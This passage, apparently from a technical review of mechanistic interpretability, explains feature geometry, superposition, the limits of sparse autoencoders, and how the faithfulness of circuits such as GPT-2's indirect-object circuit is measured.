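Latitude and longitude could form a feature that is reducible in the first way, and a set of separate directions for dog breeds would be reducible in the second. A uniform circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates depend on each other under any rotation, since fixing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. The circle is also not reducible in the second way, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

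Real activations rarely pass or fail such a test exactly. Even seven evenly spaced days are a problem, because a line can run through two of them. Engels and colleagues therefore use two graded scores. The first is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The second is the largest share of inputs that lie close to a single line (or, in more dimensions, a flat surface).

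They found candidates by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2. Days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the correct order. Out of 1,000 groups, these three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores.

They then used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether models use these circles. A circle suits this task because moving forward by one day is a rotation of 360/7 degrees. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. In Mistral, phrases such as "very late on Monday"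 also fell between Monday and Tuesday on the circle. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a well-formed circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

The interventions are better evidence than the definition. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that irreducibility is purely statistical and that its graded version may be subjective. They also found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes another example in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. A rabbit feature in a vision model occupies a few dimensions, with ears in one region and the face in another.

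### Features as states of belief

The definitions so far start from a trained network and look for structure. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, start from the training data and predict the structure in advance. They assume that a process with hidden states generates the data, emitting a token each time it moves from one state to another. An observer who sees only the tokens can hold a belief η, a list of probabilities for the hidden states. After token x, the best possible observer updates it to

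η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾·1)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one given state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their processes produces a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order, over and over. The observer knows this pattern but not where in it the sequence begins.

| Tokens seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Probability that the next token is 1 |
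|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The observer makes the same prediction for the next token before seeing any tokens and after seeing "1, 0", but its beliefs differ, and so do its predictions further ahead. The probability that the next two tokens are both 1 is 1/6 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. A belief state therefore contains more information than a next-token prediction.

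Three probabilities that add up to 1 specify a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The equivalent shape for any number of states is called a simplex. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a three-state process called Mess3, for which the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. They used linear regression to predict the belief from the 64-dimensional residual stream, and the fractal appeared in a two-dimensional subspace.

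A flexible enough regression might have produced the fractal by itself, so the researchers ran controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle. Transformers have no general tendency to form fractals. In the LessWrong discussion *Is it accurate to summarize the headline result as follows?*, one of the researchers explains that they chose this process because a fractal would make the test demanding.

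Here a feature is a point in a simplex, and the researchers know beforehand what its coordinates mean because they built the process. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text. Regression also shows only that the beliefs can be decoded. *Simplex Progress Report July 2025* extends the prediction from simplices to other convex shapes, again using artificial processes.

### More features than dimensions

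A layer with m neurons has room for only m perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks nevertheless encode more than m features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when this pays. Its input x has n features, each of which is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses x to m < n dimensions by h = Wx and rebuilds it as

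x′ = ReLU( WᵀWx + b )

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction for feature i. Training minimises the loss

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

averaged over inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the model represents more features. The second measures interference between directions that are not perpendicular. For a linear model, representing more than m features always adds more to the second sum than it takes from the first, so the model keeps the m most important features and drops the others.

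With a ReLU, if only feature i is active, at strength 1, the interference term becomes Σⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². ReLU sets negative overlaps to zero, so they no longer add to the loss. Two features can therefore share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, W = (1, −1). The model reconstructs either feature perfectly when it is active alone, but if both are active at full strength, they cancel and the model recovers neither.

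Sparsity determines whether sharing a dimension is worth the risk. Suppose the two features are equally important and each is active with probability p = 1 − S. Sharing the dimension, with no bias, gives an average loss of p²/3. Dropping one feature and always guessing its mean gives p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is better when p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.1 its loss is about one ninth as large.

Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of five features of unequal importance in a model with two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

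In a regular pentagon, each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two, so each feature overlaps with its neighbours by cos 72° = 0.31 and with the others by cos 144° = −0.81. With unit-length directions and no bias, the model rebuilds its input as follows.

| Active features, at strength 1 | x′₁ | x′₂ | x′₃ | x′₄ | x′₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
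| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When a single feature is active, the output also contains two faint false signals. A small negative bias reduces these, and the directions in the trained models are slightly longer to compensate. The last row shows a serious error, since feature 2 is absent but has the strongest output. At 90 per cent sparsity, however, 92 per cent of inputs have at most one active feature.

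Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension a feature occupies by dividing ‖Wᵢ‖² by the sum of the squared dot products of all the directions, including Wᵢ, with the unit vector along Wᵢ. In the pentagon, each feature occupies 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5 of a dimension, so the five features together fill the two dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives all features equal importance and distinguishes three phases: no superposition, partial superposition in which the model still drops some features, and full superposition in which it represents them all.

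Superposition works better in high dimensions than two-dimensional examples suggest. The overlap between two random unit vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, and the probability that its size exceeds ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so if N is below exp(dε²/4), some set of N vectors has no overlap larger than ε. With 10,000 dimensions and a permitted overlap of 0.1, this guarantees that a set of about 70 billion directions exists, and doubling the number of dimensions squares that number.

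### Storing features and computing with them

A network must also compute with its features, which takes more resources than storing them. Hänni and colleagues study how to compute "i and j" for every pair among m yes-or-no features, of which at most s are active at once. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1), like h2 in the exclusive-or network, and needs m(m − 1)/2 neurons.

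The construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron responds when at least two of them are active. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both i and j gives an estimate of "i and j". Other active features disturb a few of these neurons, but averaging keeps the error small when s is small. The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m if the inputs arrive separately, and roughly as √m if they arrive in superposition. Errors build up over many layers, so deep networks need extra layers to correct them, and the required width grows roughly as m^(2/3).

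A sufficiently wide layer with random weights also represents all these pairs strongly. A probe can therefore find a feature in a layer that never learned to compute it. Hänni and colleagues conclude that successful probing may be weak evidence that a network uses a concept, and they say the same caution applies to features from sparse autoencoders.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound on the number of neurons in networks whose inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. The proof for error-free networks is a counting argument. There are so many ways to choose which m′ pairs to compute, each requiring different weights, that describing the weights takes at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so with a constant number of bits per weight, n must be at least on the order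 of √(m′ log m′). A similar bound holds for networks that make some errors.

At most, n neurons can compute on the order of n²/log n features, although they can store exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also give an error-free construction for the case where only a few features are active at once. It computes m′ features with about √m′ · log m′ neurons, which is close to the lower bound on neurons. These results limit how many features a circuit can compute, but not how many a researcher can find by searching activations.

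### The renewed case for neurons

These models all show that superposition is possible and efficient, but whether trained networks rely on it is an empirical question. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their results would carry over to such networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence and that most neurons are already legible.

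Cammarata helped produce that evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. He now says that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

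Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, and he blames this on the model's design too. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

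He reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B in which about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that he started at OpenAI had rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its job step by step. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

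Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. For example, the uses of the "do it yourself" neuron look unrelated to anyone who has not followed its training. A label for when a neuron is active also does not describe what later layers do with its activation. The audit covers neurons, whereas the weekday circles lie in the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special status.

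The essay conflicts with the priorities of other researchers, including his former co-author. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, had called superposition in a network's weights a central issue for explaining circuits in general rather than one example at a time. Balsam, Cammarata's colleague at Goodfire, takes a middle position, considering perceptron layers already fairly sparse and tractable but expecting the residual stream and attention to need other tools.

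The disagreement arises partly because "feature" has no agreed definition. Cammarata counts a small network's general car neuron as clean because it has one coherent job. Under the definition that Elhage and colleagues preferred, a feature is anything a sufficiently large network would represent with its own neuron. Cammarata's larger networks have separate neurons for different kinds of car, so under this definition the small network's car neuron combines several features.

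## When features can be recovered from activations

In matrix form, the linear representation hypothesis is

x = Dz

The columns of the matrix D, called the dictionary, are the feature directions. The entries of z, called the code, are the strengths of the features on one input. Researchers can record as many activations x as they like, and the recovery problem is to work out both D and z from x alone. Infinitely many pairs of D and z fit the same activations unless something restricts them. The usual restriction is sparsity, meaning that only a few entries of z are nonzero on any one input.

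### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that estimates D and z together. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, computes one number for each of the autoencoder's units, which usually far outnumber the dimensions of x. These units are called latents, which leaves the word "feature" for whatever the original network encodes. The function σ sets most of the numbers to zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its activity and adds up the results. The columns of W_dec are the estimate of D, and f is the estimate of z. Training minimises

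‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

where S is a penalty on codes that are not sparse and λ sets its weight against reconstruction error. In the earliest version σ is ReLU and S is the sum of the activities (the L1 penalty), which has the side effect of making activities too small. A TopK autoencoder needs no penalty, because its σ keeps the k largest activities and sets the rest to zero.

A transcoder has the same two steps as an autoencoder, but it takes the input of a perceptron layer and predicts that layer's output y, so the first term of the loss becomes ‖y − ŷ‖². It is therefore a sparse substitute for the layer's computation, whereas an autoencoder describes the layer's activations.

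### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose first that D is known and its columns have length 1. Its coherence μ is the largest overlap, ignoring sign, between two different columns. A classical theorem guarantees that a code with k active features is the only one that sparse for its activation if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

The proof is by contradiction. If two such codes gave the same x, their difference c would satisfy Dc = 0 and have at most 2k non-zero entries. The column with the largest entry in c would have to be cancelled by at most 2k − 1 others, each overlapping with it by at most μ. That requires μ(2k − 1) ≥ 1, which the condition excludes.

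In the pentagon from the previous section, μ is 0.81, so the right-hand side is 1.12 and the theorem covers only k = 1. Recovery can indeed fail with two active features. Because W₁ + W₃ = 0.62·W₂, features 1 and 3 at full strength produce exactly the same activation as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. The sparsest code for that activation uses only feature 2, which is wrong if features 1 and 3 were the active ones.

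High dimensions help less than one might hope. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, train autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 768-dimensional activations, with 40 latents active at a time. By a standard result called the Welch bound, 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.0325, so the theorem cannot cover more than 15 active features whatever the dictionary. But it is a worst-case theorem, and typical codes are often recoverable well beyond it. Nelson and colleagues use a different condition, the restricted isometry property:

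(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

They require this condition only for combinations of latents that occur in the data. They prove that two independently trained autoencoders must have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes if the condition holds, reconstruction error is low, and the combinations are varied enough.

When D is unknown, the best possible result is uniqueness up to order and scale, since doubling a column and halving its strengths leaves Dz unchanged. Classical proofs of this often assume that the codes are random. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) replaces randomness with explicit conditions. Each activation must contain only a few features, and the directions must be nearly perpendicular. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that contain any particular second feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number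 of features. With a million features, 1/√n is one in a thousand. Language breaks the last condition if it has separate features for "lion" and "animal", because every input that contains the first also contains the second.

Nobody has established that trained networks meet such conditions. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says that features would have to be one-dimensional, sparse enough for the theorem in question, and identifiable from the layer under study. It adds that an autoencoder can return a reconstruction even when the features violate these assumptions. So a low reconstruction error, even a certified one, isn't evidence that the features were recovered.

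### Theorems about autoencoders

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions. The first feature has its own axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. The autoencoder finds all three directions correctly, but when the true strengths are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the latents are (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature is the strongest of the three, yet its latent is smaller than the first feature's. The reconstruction is still perfect because the opposed features cancel to 0.2 in the activation. Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact in the limit where features are so rare that no two are active together, provided that the overlaps between directions are zero or negative.

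Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the analysis to transcoders and to crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers at once. They approximate the loss by treating the features one at a time, and show that this approximate loss is zero whenever each feature is reconstructed correctly on its own. This can happen even when each latent responds to several features. For example, two ReLU latents with encoder directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) both respond to features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a decoder that inverts the mixture restores each feature exactly.

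Training can also get stuck before the error reaches zero. In an example from the same paper, one latent responds to both features and decodes either one as (1/2, 1/2), while the other latent is never active. No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the error. Practitioners already restart such dead latents during training, and Tang and colleagues found that restarting them lowered the final loss of an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B.

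The one-at-a-time approximation is a serious limitation because the bound on its error grows with the square of the average number of active features, so the bound is informative only when that number is well below one. The paper's benchmark has 1,000 features with about ten active at a time, far above that range. A feature counted as found if some latent's encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. By this measure, a TopK autoencoder still found 84.9 per cent of the features, a transcoder 23.6 per cent and a ReLU autoencoder none.

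Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their training algorithm aligns at least one latent with each feature. The full algorithm adjusts each latent's bias so that the latent is active at a chosen rate. The proof simplifies considerably, assuming fixed biases, random feature directions, and latents that do not influence each other during training. The co-occurrence condition seems to matter outside the proof too. In simulations with n = 256 features, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n = 1/16.

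### Splitting and absorption

Autoencoders of different sizes learn different dictionaries of latents from the same activations. In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small autoencoder is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. For example, one latent for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as characters) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific latent represents the general feature on those inputs instead.

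Absorption follows from the sparsity objective. Suppose a network has perpendicular unit directions for "starts with L" and "lion". The faithful code for the word "lion" has both latents active at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. If the lion latent's direction instead points halfway between the two, that latent alone reconstructs the activation perfectly at strength √2. The number of active latents falls from 2 to 1 and the total activity falls to about 1.41, but the "starts with L" latent now has to stay off for "lion".

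*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the sparsity loss for a general feature and a specific one falls steadily as absorption increases. *C²R* (2026) proves that both the L1 penalty and TopK favour splitting and absorption over the correct code when reconstruction is equally good. Training for longer therefore does not fix these problems. *C²R* adds a loss term that compares codes across samples. Others have proposed choosing dictionaries by description length instead of sparsity.

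A sparse autoencoder can merge even unrelated features into a single latent. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents would match these features, with two active for a blue square. If there were instead nine latents, one for each combination, only one would need to be active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours learning "blue square" as a single latent when the autoencoder is large enough.

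They then tested whether autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Latents unlike any in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstruction, so it had missed some information altogether. To test whether latents could be broken down, they trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. A latent for Einstein decomposed into science, famous people, German and a few others, including words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time.

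The second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of the latents they describe. But the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger dictionary gets closer to the true list of features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

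### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Because latents have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

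Only 42 per cent of the 32,768 latents were shared across seeds, and only 30 per cent for autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of latents still appeared in only one dictionary. Many of these had good explanations, so a single run probably misses interpretable latents. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

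Similar dictionaries don't guarantee similar codes either. On Pythia 160M, Nelson and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.81 between matched directions from two TopK runs, but only about 40 per cent of the latents active in either run on a given input were active in both. Letting latents take negative values raised this to 63 per cent. A more powerful encoder made the codes almost perfectly reproducible on synthetic data, but on Pythia it gave the least agreement, about 38 per cent, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error.

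Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across many models and autoencoder designs, they found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic model, they also show that different runs can find the same low-dimensional subspace but divide it into different latents. For example, if the weekdays lie on a circle in a plane, the plane has no natural pair of axes, so each run can choose a different pair. If that is the usual cause of the disagreement, subspaces are a better target for recovery than single latents, and the labels people attach to single latents remain in doubt.

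### Autoencoders on random networks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by asking a language model to describe each latent and then testing whether the description predicts where the latent is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. The trained and random models had similar scores in many settings, especially at larger sizes. When they instead gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores dropped to near chance.

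A possible explanation is that text is already sparse and random layers preserve that structure. A latent that responds to only one word is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues did find that latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few. Their result shows that a high average score is not enough to establish that autoencoders succeed on trained models, and that random networks belong in the comparison. They stress that it does not show that autoencoders fail on trained models.

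### Comparisons on practical tasks

A dictionary could be useful without being the true one, and researchers have tested whether autoencoders are useful in practice. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether they help to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Linear probes did better and took little compute, and the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly reports that combining autoencoders with standard classifiers did not consistently beat combining the standard classifiers alone. Simple baselines also matched autoencoders at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets.

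These results are weak evidence about whether the latents are true features. A probe learns from labelled examples of the concept it has to detect, whereas an autoencoder has to find concepts without labels. The harmful-intent test also depends on the assumption that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts. If that is false, even a perfect dictionary might perform worse than a probe. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the team that ran the classifier comparison, says that it is reasonable to keep working on autoencoders because future ones may be useful for understanding and controlling networks, but that this is different from believing the current ones are great.

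## Circuits and how their faithfulness is measured

Researchers can look for circuits without settling what a feature is, because the nodes of a circuit can be whole components of the model. Most published circuits use perceptron layers and attention heads as nodes. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head determines which earlier tokens to copy information from and what information to copy.

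Because a circuit is only a subgraph, it can't run by itself: its nodes still expect values from the nodes outside it. Its definition therefore needs a rule that supplies those values. If node u normally has activation a_u and the rule replaces it with ã_u, the circuit C of a network M computes

C(x) = M( x | do(a_u = ã_u) for every u outside C )

where "do" marks an intervention. When a circuit consists of edges, the rule applies to each connection separately, so a node can send its real activation along one edge and a replacement along another.

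The exclusive-or network shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a researcher keeps one of its two hidden neurons and replaces the other. Over the four inputs, h1 averages 1 and h2 averages 1/4. The accuracy of each one-neuron circuit is as follows.

| Replacement for the other neuron | Only h1 kept | Only h2 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 75% | 50% |
| Its mean | 75% | 75% |
| Its value on a random input | 69% | 69% |

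With h1 set to zero, the output is −2·h2, which always reads as 0 and is right half the time. With h1 set to its mean, the output is 1 − 2·h2, which computes "not both" and is right on three of the four inputs. The neuron h2 does the same thing in both cases, so the 25-point gain in accuracy comes from a constant that the researcher supplied. The ablation rule also affects how the two circuits compare, since h1 looks better than h2 under zero ablation but ties with it under the other rules.

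### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs indirect-object identification, where a sentence that names John twice and Mary once should continue with "Mary". In their explanation, the model finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this signal to turn the attention of a last group, the name movers, away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" to the output.

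Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output by path patching, which replaces one head's output along chosen paths with its output on a different prompt and then recomputes everything downstream. The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Because most heads matter only at certain tokens, it contains 1.1 per cent of all pairs of a head and a token position.

The replacement rule was mean ablation over similar sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The mean preserves information that all these sentences share, including that a name should come next, and removes information about which name occurs twice.

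They measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities, and F is the average logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. For the full model, F(M) = 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other on a typical prompt. Writing C∖K for the circuit without the nodes in K, they set three criteria:

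- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every node v in C, there is a subset K of the other nodes in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Completeness tests whether a circuit leaves out redundant components. Suppose a network has two identical chains of components, and either is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit containing only one chain is faithful but incomplete, because removing that chain leaves the circuit empty, while the network still works through the other chain. Minimality also accounts for redundancy, by testing each node after removing others that might compensate for it.

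The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, so it recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Every node passed the minimality test, although some changed the score by only about 1 per cent of F(M). The circuit did less well on completeness. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for subsets with large gaps found one of 3.09, nearly as large as F(M) itself.

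Ablating all the name movers unexpectedly reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. The circuit includes eight of these backup heads. A simpler circuit without the backups, and without some heads that lower the correct name's score, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. The simpler circuit is the better explanation if judged by faithfulness alone, and only the completeness tests count against it.

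The count of 26 heads also excludes the perceptron layers, which Wang and colleagues never ablated when scoring the circuit. Ablating any one of these layers except the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The circuit therefore describes how attention moves the names around when the perceptron layers are left intact.

Another test used the explanation to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary in the middle, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the original prompts. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that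 someone could have found such prompts without the circuit, but the result is still evidence about the algorithm that a score on the original prompts cannot provide.

### How the method moves the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated the 87 per cent figure under other reasonable choices of test design. They list six choices behind any ablation test: how finely to divide the network; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what values to substitute; at which tokens to intervene; whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

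Wang and colleagues described their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores, as did replacing activations with those from single prompts rather than with means. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero, which occur when the circuit favours the wrong name.

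The faithfulness score even depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89 per cent. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average to 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores for their circuit too. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a good average partly reflects large errors that cancel.

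The score also depends on word order. It was consistently higher for prompts that repeat the first name, such as "John and Mary … John gave … to", than for prompts that repeat the second. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a similar asymmetry for circuits found by an algorithm, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge. The circuits kept 5 per cent of GPT-2's edges. A circuit found on prompts that repeat the second name scored −0.12 on those prompts and 0.20 on prompts that repeat the first name. The circuit found on prompts that repeat the first name scored 0.12 on those same prompts.

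Miller and colleagues consider some of these methods wrong, and recommend testing a circuit made of edges by ablating edges. But they also show that some choices have no correct answer, using a small transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program. The program outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information and breaks the program, so by that test the edge belongs to the circuit. It doesn't belong if the test is to substitute the edge's value from another input, because that changes nothing.

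Earlier researchers treated the circuit required under zero ablation as correct, and gave three discovery algorithms lower scores for missing parts of it. Those algorithms, however, substituted values from other inputs instead of zeros. Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit required under that substitution and made all three work on edges. Each then recovered the circuit perfectly.

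In the indirect-object task, a circuit tested with zero ablation must contain everything needed to produce the right name, including the parts that signal that a name comes next. Mean ablation leaves that signal in place, so the circuit needs only the parts that pick between the names. A claim that a circuit is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it states which replacement rule was used.

### Comparing circuits with chance

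A score of 87 per cent is also hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary subgraph would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to do better than each other. Formally, |P(s(C) > s(M)) − 1/2| < 0.1, where s is the score on the task.
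- Independence: when everything in the circuit is knocked out, the remaining network's performance is statistically independent of the full model's.
- Minimality: the circuit has no unnecessary edges. To judge an edge, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and compare the effect of removing the edge with the effect of removing edges from those paths.

They applied the tests to six circuits, two from compiled transformers and four from trained models. The four from trained models perform induction (after "A B … A", predict B), docstring completion (predict the next variable name in a Python function's documentation), greater-than comparison (complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year) and indirect object identification.

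| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from very small transformers. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, both from GPT-2, fail every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not reveal a violation, and the researchers did not measure how often their tests miss one.

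Despite these failures, the circuits are not arbitrary. In a looser test, the two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model. The tenth that a random circuit leaves out usually includes something important.

When Shi and colleagues knocked out either GPT-2 circuit by replacing its activations with values from corrupted prompts, they did more damage than when they knocked out the entire model the same way. The effect disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead (zero ablation). They conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly when the replacement values come from corrupted prompts.

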